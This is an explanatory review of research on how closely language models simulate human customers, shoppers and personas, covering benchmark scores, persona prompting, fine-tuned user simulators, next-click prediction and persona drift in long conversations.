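Suppose human customers express doubt in 10% of their turns and simulated customers in 4%. The score is then 100 × 2 × 4 ÷ 14, or about 57. Equal rates score 100. Only the ratio matters, so rare behaviours count as much as common ones. Rates of 1% and 0.4% also score 57, and a simulator that never does something people do in 1% of turns scores zero for that behaviour.

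A dimension's score is the average over its features. The User-Sim Index is the average of the four dimension scores and two other scores, one for how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's and one for task outcomes. To score outcomes, the researchers sorted the tasks into five difficulty levels and measured the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers at each level. An average gap of 12 percentage points gives an outcome score of 88.

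| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction | Ratings | Outcomes | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other groups of people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 91.9 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 88.1 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 88.9 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 82.8 | 73.5 |
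| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 90.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 75.1 | 89.9 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32.6 | 71.9 | 46.6 | 44.9 | 73.4 | 86.1 | 59.2 |

The best simulator scored 76.0, well below the 92.7 that groups of people scored when compared with one another. The largest gap was in style, where no model scored above 60.8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the human outcome score of 91.9, but its index was only 60.3, so outcomes are a poor guide to the rest of a simulator's behaviour. The behavioural scores compare averages over all customers, so even a perfect index would not show that a simulator can reproduce an individual person's behaviour.

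### How the simulated customers behaved

People often typed fragments. In one task, a customer called Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for his name and ZIP code. The participant playing him typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o answered in full sentences, added that it didn't remember the order number, and later thanked the agent for handling the return. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people.

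The simulators also tended to give more information at once. A person might open by asking for help with a return, while a simulator supplies the customer's full name, email address, order number and date. This makes the agent's task easier because it doesn't have to find out what is missing.

In an airline task, the agent pulled up the wrong reservation. The participant said so, then repeated it more tersely. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, apologised, asked for help finding the right trip, and told the agent to add three bags to the wrong reservation. A real customer who did that might pay for bags on the wrong flight.

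Selected examples can't show how common such reactions are, and the reaction score is a rough measure because it counts matching words in all of a customer's messages, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake. For example, "instead" can count as a change of approach even when the customer only prefers a red suitcase.

*TRACER* (2026) examined why simulated users seemed non-human and found similar faults. The simulated users wrote without typos, fillers or unfinished sentences, gave too much information and were too cooperative.

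Models also rated the agent more generously than people did. GPT-5.1's average rating of how human the agent seemed was higher than people's by 55% of the scale, and its overall score was higher by 18%, but it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. People considered 71% of the conversations that failed the automatic check successful. Some may not have known what the agent had changed in the database, but known faults in τ-bench's tasks and scoring could also explain part of the disagreement.

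### What role-playing participants can't show

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models playing the customer than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators put the agent in an "easy mode".

The gap may also exist because the participants were acting out instructions about somebody else's order, and could forget or misread them. If Joan Pruitt, the bus driver, were returning her own kettle, she would know which kettle she had bought and how she wanted her refund.

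In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran τ-bench's shop tasks with human participants and examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. The customer alone was at fault in 62% of the failed conversations with people and 40% of those with simulators. Some of these errors are realistic, since real customers also misunderstand things and leave out details, but others may come from following a script.

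People playing customers could also be more patient than real customers, because they have no money at stake. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to discard conversations in which participants seemed to play their parts badly. The 92.7 is therefore a benchmark for matching paid people in assigned roles, and real customers could differ from them in either direction.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulators with people in real sales conversations whose purchase decisions were on record. It found that the simulators failed to reproduce the decline in willingness to buy among the particular people who had lost interest. Making every simulated customer less agreeable wouldn't fix this, because the simulators still couldn't predict which customers were about to leave.

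### Four countries and two American dialects

Seshadri and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person completed four of 18 shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers removed names and personality cues from the instructions so that people and simulators received only the task.

The first test used all 115 shop tasks to measure how much the choice of simulator matters. The same agent completed 67.0% of the tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A gap of almost nine points could change which of two similar agents seems better if their developers used different simulators. The newer model may have seen the tasks in training, so the higher figure may not be due to how it played the customer.

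The table shows the results for participants aged 18 to 34 on the 18 tasks. The last column is the average gap, in percentage points, between the agent's success with people and with simulators at each level of difficulty.

| Participants | Agent's success | Gap from simulation |
|---|---|---|
| US, white speakers of Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
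| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| US, Black speakers of African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 |

The differences between countries could be due to chance. The difference between the two American groups was clearer once older participants were included, with success rates of 50.6% and 39.4%. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although only 22 Black participants were in that age group. The gap between dialects remained after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Race and dialect always went together in this sample, so the study can't show which features of the conversations caused the gap.

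The gaps between the simulated and human results are partly an artefact, because the researchers selected tasks by the agent's results in five simulated runs and then used those same results as the simulated success rates. If the agent failed a task all five times partly through bad luck, it would probably do better in new runs, whoever played the customer. This doesn't explain why the gap is larger for some groups, since all groups drew on the same tasks and were compared with the same simulated rates.

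As in the other study, simulated customers were too polite. They used words such as "please" and "thank you" in 39% of their turns, compared with 20% for people. However, their messages were about as long as people's, so simulators are not necessarily wordy.

### Does a richer persona help?

Zhou and colleagues tried to produce the missing behaviour by describing it in a persona prompt for GPT-5-mini, which they tested on 50 tasks. They instructed the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask questions, push back and become frustrated after errors.

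| | People | Standard prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite turns | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two turns | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Turns expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Turns containing a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Turns showing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Turns changing approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The persona made the model less polite and slower to give information, as intended, but doubled its expressions of uncertainty. The model also showed less emotion, even though the prompt asked for frustration.

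The index fell by 6.3 points, and almost four of those came from the error-reaction dimension, which is the least reliable because it depends on rare words. For example, the share of turns showing emotion fell by only six in a thousand, but this lowered the Dice score for emotion from 100 to 70. The gap in task outcomes also grew, from 0.18 to 0.29, which is better evidence that the prompt did harm. A differently worded prompt might work, since this one asked only for variety, whereas the persona in the Turing test gave exact rules for typing, such as leaving out full stops.

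When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to use polite words at most once or twice, its results moved closer to those of Black American, Indian and Kenyan participants but further from those of white American and Nigerian ones. Giving the simulator a first name and a city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai, reduced the gap for Indian participants by 7.9 points, increased it for Kenyans by 8.6 and barely changed it for Nigerians. With 18 tasks, much of this could be noise, but the results give no sign that naming a nationality reliably helps.

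Lv, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaForge*, built much fuller personas of people who use AI agents at work. They started with a real request to a chatbot and had a language model infer who might have written it. The resulting prompt described the person's situation, personality, flaws and writing style. It also contained "connected memories", which are facts about the task that the simulated user knows but has not yet mentioned. If Joan wanted help booking a flight, her memories might include that her sister will meet her at the airport and that her bad knees make a short connection risky.

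To see which parts mattered, Lv and colleagues ran 40 personas under six conditions, for 240 conversations. They used six measures, including the average length of later messages divided by the length of the first. This ratio was 0.80 with the full persona but 0.58 without the memories, because the simulated users put more into their opening message.

| Removed from the persona | Measures that changed reliably, out of 6 |
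|---|---|
| Personality traits | 1 |
| Human flaws | 1 |
| Behaviour settings | 0 |
| Connected memories | 4 |
| Everything except background and fixed rules | 5 |

Removing personality, flaws or behaviour settings one at a time produced two reliable changes in 18 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about one. The memories mattered more, probably because a simulator can't reveal details gradually if it has no more to add. The experiment didn't compare the six measures with those of real users, so it can't show that the full persona was closer to them.

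In a separate test, people read 64 transcripts without knowing their source and judged whether the user was human. They judged the user to be human in 75% of real sessions, 72% of sessions with the full persona and 66% with a reduced one. With only 16 transcripts of each kind, these differences could easily be chance. The researchers had also matched the number of turns and standardised the formatting, which removed two clues that might have exposed the simulators.

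Lv and colleagues then trained an agent on the simulated conversations. Its score on their own benchmark rose from 76.2% to 80.3%. Conversations generated without the memories raised it only to 78.9%, and those without flaws and traits to 78.2%, so personality seemed to matter more here than in the first experiment. When the researchers invented the persona before the request, the gain was only 1.2 points and could have been due to chance. A persona may help most when its details fit the task. But a language model also played the user in the benchmark, so higher scores do not show that the agent would serve people better.

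### Training a model to be the user

Another approach is to train a model on what users write. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on about 344,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT to produce the user's side. The resulting model, UserLM-8B, wrote more varied opening messages than GPT-4o and was much better at ending conversations when real users did.

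UserLM-8B was also better than GPT-4o at staying in its role. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. UserLM-8B stayed in the user's role 94% of the time, while GPT-4o did so 39% of the time and otherwise tried to answer its own question.

As the assistant, GPT-4o solved 74.6% of maths and coding problems when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. Naous and colleagues interpret the lower figure as a more realistic estimate. But UserLM-8B passed on less of the information in its instructions, and an assistant can't solve a problem if the user leaves out a requirement. Naous and colleagues had no human conversations on the same problems to compare with either figure.

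UserLM-8B did badly on τ-bench, with an index of 62.0. The other three simulators with specialised fine-tuning that Zhou and colleagues tested scored 67.2, 59.8 and 46.9. UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as a customer-service agent, and it gave almost twice as many identifiers per message as people did. All four models led to lower agent success than people did, which the researchers attribute to the simulators' trouble following complex instructions. HumanLike-7B, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, scored 59.8, while Qwen2.5-7B itself scored 69.5.

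These results show that training on human-like conversation can fail to carry over to a new task, but newer simulators have done better. *OdysSim* (2026) reports that its trained 8-billion-parameter model scored 93.2 on error reaction, close to the human score. *MIMESIS* (2026) found that simulators trained with practice in 13 kinds of realistic user behaviour scored 6.3 points higher on the User-Sim Index than those trained without it. The trained simulators still cooperated when their instructions didn't call for difficult behaviour.

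*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) found that rewarding a model for being hard to distinguish from the real user made it sound more human and kept the content similar. Rewarding it for matching the content of the user's real reply did not make it sound more human.

### Why better assistants are not better customers

More capable models did not consistently follow a persona more faithfully. Newer GPT models tended to score higher on the User-Sim Index, from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 to 73.5 for GPT-5.1, but Zhou and colleagues found no reliable relationship in the other families. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro 61.7, while the small Claude 3 Haiku scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4. When Naous and colleagues tested whether models kept to the user's role, GPT-4o-mini succeeded 80% of the time, twice as often as GPT-4o.

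Post-training is a plausible cause, because it rewards complete, helpful and orderly answers, whereas customers are often vague and impatient. These comparisons can't isolate its effect, since the models also differ in size, data and age. Binz and colleagues ran a cleaner test by comparing base models with post-trained versions of the same models. The post-trained versions were less human-like in every kind of experiment they examined, with the largest differences in language and reasoning tasks.

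They also tested whether post-training had only made the models overconfident. If it had, a model's most likely answer would have matched people's choices as often as before. It matched less often, so reduced variety can't be the whole explanation.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) argues that researchers should therefore simulate users with base models instead of trying to correct assistants. Naous and colleagues found that base models were the better starting point for training a user simulator. Before that training, however, the base version of Llama 3 8B was worse than the post-trained version at predicting what real users would write, even when both had a summary of the user's goal.

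## Predicting the next click in real shopping sessions

Online shopping leaves an exact record of what people searched for, what they clicked and when they left. Lu and colleagues used such records to test how closely models reproduce human behaviour, one action at a time. Their dataset, ShopCART, contains 230,965 actions from 31,865 sessions by 3,526 Amazon customers who had agreed to data collection. Of these sessions, 4,432 (14%) ended in a purchase, and the rest ended when the customer closed the window.

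### One session, step by step

Every session starts with a search. At each step after that, the model receives the current page and everything the shopper has seen and done so far, and predicts the next action, which can be a click, a new search or an exit. The page is in simplified HTML, the code behind a web page, with a name for every link and button. A prediction counts as correct only if it matches the shopper's action exactly, including the particular link or the words of the search.

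Suppose Joan Pruitt, the bus driver, is looking for something to support her bad knees:

| Step | Page | Joan's action | Model's prediction | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Home page | Searches "knee brase" | Not scored | – |
| 2 | Results for "knee brase" | Searches "knee brace" | Clicks the first product | No |
| 3 | Results for "knee brace" | Clicks a $19 brace | Clicks a $24 brace | No |
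| 4 | The $19 brace | Selects size large | Selects size large | Yes |
| 5 | The same page, large selected | Exits | Clicks "buy now" | No |

The model gets one of four scored steps right, or 25%. Lu and colleagues calculated this percentage for each session and averaged the results, so that long sessions would not count more than short ones.

At every step, the model receives Joan's real history, not its own earlier predictions. At step 3, for example, the input shows that she corrected her spelling, even though the model had predicted a click. Mistakes therefore can't build up, which makes the task easier than simulating a whole session from the first search.

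ShopCART does not describe the shopper in the prompt, so it shows how well prompt-only models imitate an unspecified Amazon customer, but not what a persona would add.

### Accuracy and F1

Accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model can predict purchases, because a model that never predicted one would be right in 86% of sessions. Lu and colleagues used F1 instead, which combines precision (the share of predicted purchases that really happened) with recall (the share of real purchases that the model predicted):

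F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose 14 of 100 sessions end in a purchase, and a model predicts 28 purchases, 7 of them correctly. Its precision is 25%, its recall is 50%, and its F1 is 33%. The table gives the main results and, for comparison, the scores of two simple rules, calculated from the totals for the whole dataset.

| Basis of the prediction | Exact action | F1 on purchase |
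|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompt-only | 4.25% | 11.94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, prompt-only | 11.69% | 18.54% |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompt-only | 11.86% | 20.01% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on actions | 16.67% | 26.92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on actions and explanations | 17.26% | 33.86% |
| Rule: always exit | about 14% | 0% |
| Rule: always buy at the last step | – | about 24% |

DeepSeek-R1 was the best prompt-only model on both measures, but a fine-tuned model with only 7 billion parameters clearly beat it. Fine-tuning roughly quadrupled the smaller model's accuracy.

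If the test sessions resembled the rest of the dataset, predicting an exit at every step would have been right more often than any prompt-only model, and predicting a purchase at the end of every session would have given a higher F1. The fine-tuned model beat both rules, but its accuracy was only about three points higher than the exit rule's. The margin may be even smaller, because averaging over sessions probably favours the exit rule, whose one correct prediction per session counts for more when the session is short.

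*Shop-R1* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on a larger version of the same data and added reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for predictions that match what the shopper did. This raised the exact accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model from 16.76% with ordinary fine-tuning to 27.72%. But 512 of the 1,879 test actions were exits, so always predicting an exit would have scored 27.2%.

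About four-fifths of the model's correct predictions were exits. It correctly predicted 82% of exits but only about 7.5% of clicks and searches, up from 4.4% before reinforcement learning. A model a sixth of its size reached the same overall accuracy, 27.72%, almost entirely by predicting exits. The larger model did learn a little about what shoppers click and type, but less than its overall accuracy suggests.

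### Learning from invented explanations

Amazon's logs don't record why anyone clicked, so Lu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a reason for each action, using recordings of real customers thinking aloud as examples. If a shopper clicked the filter for ratings of four stars and up, the reason might be that they wanted comfortable clothes and were looking for well-reviewed ones. The model they trained learned to write the reason before the action.

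These explanations raised F1 in all six fine-tuned models but raised accuracy in only four. Accuracy rose from 5% to 16% in the smallest Qwen model and fell from 11% to 8% in the smallest Llama. Lu and colleagues don't claim that the explanations match what shoppers were thinking. The explanations may help by making the model identify what the page offers before it chooses.

Claude's explanations may also have leaked hints about the shopper's next step. The prompt asked Claude to explain every action in a shopping journey, so its explanation of an early step could reflect what the shopper did later. The models then received the explanations of past steps as part of the history.

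### Too eager to buy

Real shoppers made 2.82 searches per session on average and rarely used filters. Prompt-only models tended to keep the original search, use filters too often and buy too much. One shopper who had searched for "tee conector" corrected the spelling and searched again. The fine-tuned Qwen model predicted this, while Claude clicked a product already on the page. Fine-tuning also brought the mix of searches, clicks and purchases closer to the human one.

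Lu and colleagues suspect that developers have optimised language models to complete tasks, which in shopping means buying something. This explanation also fits the simulated customers who were too cooperative in conversation. The researchers' prompt may also have contributed, because it told the model to pretend to be a user "searching for a product to purchase" and to exit if unsatisfied with the results. Real people also leave for other reasons, such as having only wanted to check a price or needing to catch a bus.

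### How predictable is a click?

A score of 17% is hard to judge because nobody knows how predictable a shopper's next click is. The score would be excellent if the highest achievable were 20%, but poor if clicks were almost fully predictable. For surveys, researchers can estimate this limit by asking people the same question again after two weeks and comparing the answers. There is no such retest benchmark for the next click, because a shopper who repeats a session already knows what the pages contain.

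The limit on accuracy could be low. Suppose that, on a certain page, Joan has a 30% chance of clicking one brace, a 25% chance of clicking another, a 25% chance of searching again and a 20% chance of leaving. Even with these exact probabilities, a simulator that always chose the most likely action would be right only 30% of the time. As with survey answers, a more realistic simulator that chose each action as often as Joan does would be right less often, 25.5% of the time.

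Lu and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing typos and half-random clicks that even the same person might not repeat. They suggest giving partial credit for equivalent actions, such as two searches with the same intent. Shoppers also respond to photographs and page layout, which the simplified HTML leaves out, so the models may have lacked the information needed to predict some clicks.

The unpredictability of individual clicks explains only part of the prompt-only models' errors. It would lower exact accuracy, but it would not make a model buy too often or search too little over thousands of steps. A good simulator should match how often shoppers buy and search overall, even if it can't predict any particular click.

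In *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior*, Tang, Mi and colleagues (2026) reward a simulator for whole sessions instead of single actions. One part of the reward compares how many times the simulator and the real shopper clicked, added to the cart and bought. Another checks whether the simulator chose products from categories similar to the shopper's. Rewarding whole sessions avoids training the simulator to copy accidents, such as scrolling too far and then straight back. However, a simulator can score well even if it never makes the same choice as the shopper at the same moment.

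### Newer models

Lu and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so 11.86% may be far below what a prompt can achieve in late 2026. The results for newer models measure something slightly different.

*Architecture-Sensitive Supervised Fine-Tuning for Screen-Conditioned Action Prediction* (Bissa, Vyas and Jain, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on PiSAR, a benchmark that combines personas, intentions and screenshots with a person's reason for acting. The models wrote the reason, and a program scored how closely its meaning matched the recorded one, with 1 as a perfect match. Claude scored 0.459 and GPT-5.5 0.482, while a fine-tuned Qwen model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.783. A larger Gemma model scored only 0.441 after the same training, so fine-tuning did not work with every model.

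The gap of 0.30 is large, but it measures how well the models match the recorded reasons, not how well they predict clicks. Two people can give the same reason and click different products. Some recorded reasons are very short ("check cart"). A fine-tuned model can learn that style from its training data, whereas the two larger models received no examples.

Most of the test also differs from real shopping. Of its 661 items, 542 came from app-store reviews, which Bissa and colleagues paired with the app's marketing screenshots and with demographic profiles from a Pew survey. The persona in those items therefore described someone other than the reviewer. The researchers did not test the models without personas, and their company has not released the data, which it uses in its product.

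*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) tested models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on records of real behaviour. In one published example, most models predicted that a person would add a product to the cart, but the person did not. This suggests that newer models may still predict buying too often, although a single example is weak evidence.

### Adding and removing the persona

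To measure what a persona contributes, researchers need to know the shoppers' personalities and habits. *OPeRA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) collected this information from 51 people who shopped on Amazon as usual for four weeks. A browser extension recorded 692 sessions and occasionally prompted shoppers to explain what they had just done, collecting 604 explanations.

Each persona included demographics, Big Five personality results and answers about shopping habits, such as brand loyalty and attention to price. Some participants also gave a 20-minute interview. Joan's persona might describe her as someone who looks for the best value, reads reviews before buying and dislikes too much choice.

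Wang and colleagues tested four prompt-only models on 90 sessions by 15 of these people, with 902 scored actions. Much of the same team then trained Qwen2.5-7B on the OPeRA data in *Customer-R1* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025). The table combines the two studies. The outcome score averages the F1 scores for purchases and exits, weighted by how common each is, so it isn't comparable with the purchase scores for ShopCART.

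| Model | Exact action, with persona | Exact action, without | Outcome, with persona | Outcome, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompt-only | 21.51% | 22.06% | 47.54% | 58.47% |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompt-only | 14.75% | 15.52% | 46.36% | 48.86% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompt-only | 10.75% | 10.75% | 43.52% | 43.10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompt-only | 8.31% | 8.31% | 36.64% | 33.21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompt-only | 7.32% | 10.20% | 41.11% | 35.88% |
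| Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning | 24.72% | 26.27% | 40.51% | 32.46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 35.14% | 35.37% | 75.85% | 60.95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 39.58% | 37.80% | 79.45% | 59.73% |

The persona did not raise the accuracy of any prompt-only model. For GPT-4.1, the difference was five actions out of 902, which could easily be chance. Training had a much larger effect, raising Qwen's accuracy from 7% to between 25% and 40%, depending on the method. Only the model with both kinds of training was more accurate with the persona, by 1.8 points, or 16 actions.

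The prompt may be one reason for these small effects. It told the model to use the persona only where it fitted the shopping journey naturally and added, in capitals, "DO NOT RELY ON IT". A model that followed this instruction would change few of its predictions, so the studies don't show how much a persona could change them if the prompt encouraged the model to use it.

The persona helped the trained models much more in predicting whether a session would end in a purchase. It raised the outcome score of the model with both kinds of training by almost 20 points. The gain for the model with fine-tuning alone is less certain, because another table in *Customer-R1* gives that model's outcome score with the persona as 66.29%. Prompt-only models showed no consistent benefit, and GPT-4.1 did considerably worse with the persona.

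These outcome scores come from only 90 sessions, and the gain may not carry over to new people. It is unclear from the published description whether the training data included other sessions by the same shoppers. If it did, the model could have used the persona to identify individual shoppers. It might have learned that a certain 30-year-old engineer usually buys, without learning how her traits lead her to buy. Testing the model on shoppers who were absent from training would settle this.

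Wang and colleagues also gave the fully trained model personas that belonged to other people. Its accuracy fell by more than ten points to 28.94%, and its outcome score fell to 48.41%, both well below the results with no persona. The model was therefore using the description, and a wrong one misled it badly. A correct persona improved accuracy by only 1.8 points.

The OPeRA scores are higher than the ShopCART scores partly because about 60% of the filtered OPeRA sessions ended in a purchase, compared with 14% in ShopCART. OPeRA recruited people who planned to buy something, paid them for weeks in which they completed a purchase session, and counted adding an item to the cart as a purchase. Still, 40 of the 90 OPeRA test sessions ended in an exit, and Claude and Llama never predicted one, even though their prompts didn't tell them they were looking for something to buy.

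### Why a true description leaves the next step open

GPT-4.1's most common error was clicking on the wrong thing, which it did on 61% of scored steps. A persona can rarely prevent this because it stays the same throughout a session while the shopper's actions change. Whether she searches or reads a review at a given step also depends on what is on the page and what she has already found out.

Suppose Joan opens exactly two reviews in every session of ten scored steps. A persona that included this habit would be completely accurate, but it would give only a 20% chance that any particular step was a review. The page and the history could improve this estimate, for example by showing that she has just opened a product she likes, but they are already in the prompt without the persona. The persona is more useful for predicting the outcome of the session, since a habit such as leaving without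 buying can show in the result whatever steps she took.

The session history may also make much of a persona redundant. If Joan has already searched for a knee brace and sorted the results by price, telling the model that she has bad knees and is careful with money adds little.

Hou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ShopMind*, argue that simulators should represent how a shopper's beliefs about the products, her doubts and her intentions change during a session. The same discount may look like a bargain to one shopper and a sign of poor quality to another, and either may change her mind after reading a review. Their system keeps a written record of the shopper's state of mind and updates it only when a page contains useful information.

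Several actions can still suit the same person in the same state. If Joan is unsure whether a brace will fit, she might open the size guide, read reviews or contact customer service. Hou and colleagues therefore have the system propose several actions and simulate what would follow from each. When two or more fit the shopper's description and inferred state about equally well, a second model, trained on real shopping sessions, picks the one that people are most likely to take. Hou and colleagues report improvements of 18.0% in personalisation and 19.6% in realism over the strongest alternatives.

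## Keeping a persona over a long conversation

An agent that plays a patient, a pupil or a council member has to keep its persona through dozens of replies. Many gradually depart from it, as the party host in Smallville did. This persona drift is more abrupt in simulated patients. A model playing someone with depression may turn cheerful after a few kind words, so a developer who tested an AI therapist on it would overestimate how well the therapist works.

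### Three checks for drift

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, measured drift in three roles: a patient talking to a therapist, a student talking to a teacher, and a stranger making conversation. They had another model, Llama-3.1-70B, judge the agent's replies with three checks:

- **Agreement with the prompt** is the share of replies that fit the persona. The judge sees one reply at a time, without the rest of the conversation.
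- **Agreement between lines** is the share of replies, after the first, that contradict none of the agent's earlier ones. The judge sees the conversation but not the persona.
- **Stable answers** is the share of multiple-choice questions about the persona that the agent answers correctly at successive points in the conversation. The judge writes the questions and marks the answers.

Suppose Joan Pruitt, the bus driver, is the patient. Her persona describes her as depressed since the spring, sleeping badly, no longer singing in the choir and sure that nothing will help. The therapist asks about her week and suggests a breathing exercise. After each reply, the agent also answers whether she still sings in the choir and whether she expects to get better.

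| Joan's reply | Fits the persona | Fits her earlier replies | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm awake by three most nights." | Yes | – | 2 of 2 |
| "My sister Carol drove me here." | Yes | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| "I'm an only child, so I just get on with it." | Yes | No | 2 of 2 |
| "That breathing thing worked. I feel wonderful!" | No | Yes | 1 of 2 |

Joan scores 3/4 (75%) for agreement with the prompt, 2/3 (67%) for agreement between lines and 7/8 (88%) for stable answers. Her persona doesn't mention brothers or sisters, so only a comparison with her earlier replies can reveal the contradiction about her sister. Her sudden recovery contradicts the persona but none of her earlier replies, because someone who sleeps badly can still feel wonderful for a moment.

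In the experiment, Llama-8B playing a patient scored 66%, 68% and 78% on the three checks. Two larger models also had trouble with the patient role. In a smaller sample, Llama-70B fitted the patient persona in 64% of replies and Qwen3-32B in 46%, compared with 97% and 99% when they played a stranger making conversation.

In long conversations, agreement between lines can be a misleading measure of how well a model keeps its persona. For two of the models, it rose as conversations got longer, while agreement with the prompt fell. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that replies that depart from the persona tend to agree with one another. For example, if Joan stays cheerful for another 40 replies, contrary to her persona, most of those replies will agree with each other.

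The judge also makes mistakes, although people checking the patients' replies against the persona agreed with it on 88% of them and with each other on about 75%. In one published student conversation, the judge's explanations described all five replies as suiting the student's way of learning, but it marked three of them as contradictions, which gave a score of 40%.

### Why a persona fades

One proposed cause is that the persona receives less attention as the conversation grows. To compute each new word, a model divides its attention over the earlier text in proportions that add up to 1. If attention were spread evenly, the share given to a 100-word persona would fall from a half to a twentieth as the conversation after it grew from 100 words to 1,900. Real attention is far from even, but the persona still makes up less and less of the text.

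*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) traces this explanation to a 2024 study by Li and colleagues, which found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. Li and colleagues also designed a change to the model that guarantees the prompt a minimum share of attention. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) notes that the drift finding came from Llama-2-70B talking to itself. That is an old model, so the eight-round figure is not a limit for current ones.

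A second proposed cause is that models drift back towards the assistant character they learned in post-training. This could explain why the larger models kept up a stranger's persona so much better than a patient's, which fading attention alone would not explain. A hopeless patient is much further from the assistant character than a friendly stranger is. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that post-training encourages overly cheerful replies, which would conflict with playing someone depressed.

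Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a direction in models' hidden states that tracks how assistant-like a model is at a given moment. They had three models answer the same 240 questions as themselves and in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the hidden states for each role. The axis is the difference between two averages:

axis = average state as the assistant − average state across the roles

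Projecting the hidden states of any later reply onto this axis shows how close the model is to its usual assistant character. Consultant and reviewer personas lie near the assistant end, and ghost and bard personas lie near the other.

Moving a model along the axis also changes its behaviour. When the researchers told Qwen 3 32B that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that Alibaba had developed it. After they pushed its hidden states away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. This is indirect evidence of a pull towards the assistant, since the prompt alone did not displace it. But the researchers chose roles close to the assistant for this test because models tended to keep their AI identity in them.

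Lu and colleagues measured drift in the opposite direction, with models leaving the assistant character rather than sliding back into it from a human persona. They gave the models no persona and had other models play the users, in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it when users disclosed distress or pressed them about their own nature. The content of the user's latest message predicted most of the variation in a model's position on the axis, so the conversation partner may matter as much as any fixed pull on the model.

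Sometimes an agent adopts its partner's identity, which researchers call echoing. In one conversation that Abdulhai and colleagues published, a community liaison from West Virginia chats with an artist from Duluth. The artist starts calling herself a community liaison, and the liaison then repeats her sentence about Duluth's parks word for word.

In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) reduced such confusion by changing only the labels in the conversation history. One agent's words are the other agent's input, so their software marks every earlier line as "self" or "partner" from the point of view of the agent speaking next. People found echoing in 9–82% of conversations with ordinary labels, depending on which models were talking, and in none with the new labels.

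Luo and Laban also asked agents about their concerns, emotions and motivations before and during conversations, and measured how far the meaning of the answers shifted. The new labels reduced the shift in eight of nine comparisons but did not remove it. Confusion about who said what is therefore one of several causes of drift.

A partner can also influence an agent in subtler ways than echoing. Ko and Geiping had models debate a proposal with each other for 20 turns and found that each model tended to settle into its own style and draw its partner towards it. Claude Haiku strongly influenced other models, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. The debaters had no human persona, but the result suggests that the same simulated patient may behave differently when a different model plays the therapist.

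### Reminders during the conversation

If the persona fades because it is far back in the text, repeating it should help. Leins and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two models with public weights. Each model played a student with moderate or strong symptoms of ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. The researchers ran 1,200 conversations, each with 14 turns by the student and 14 by the friend.

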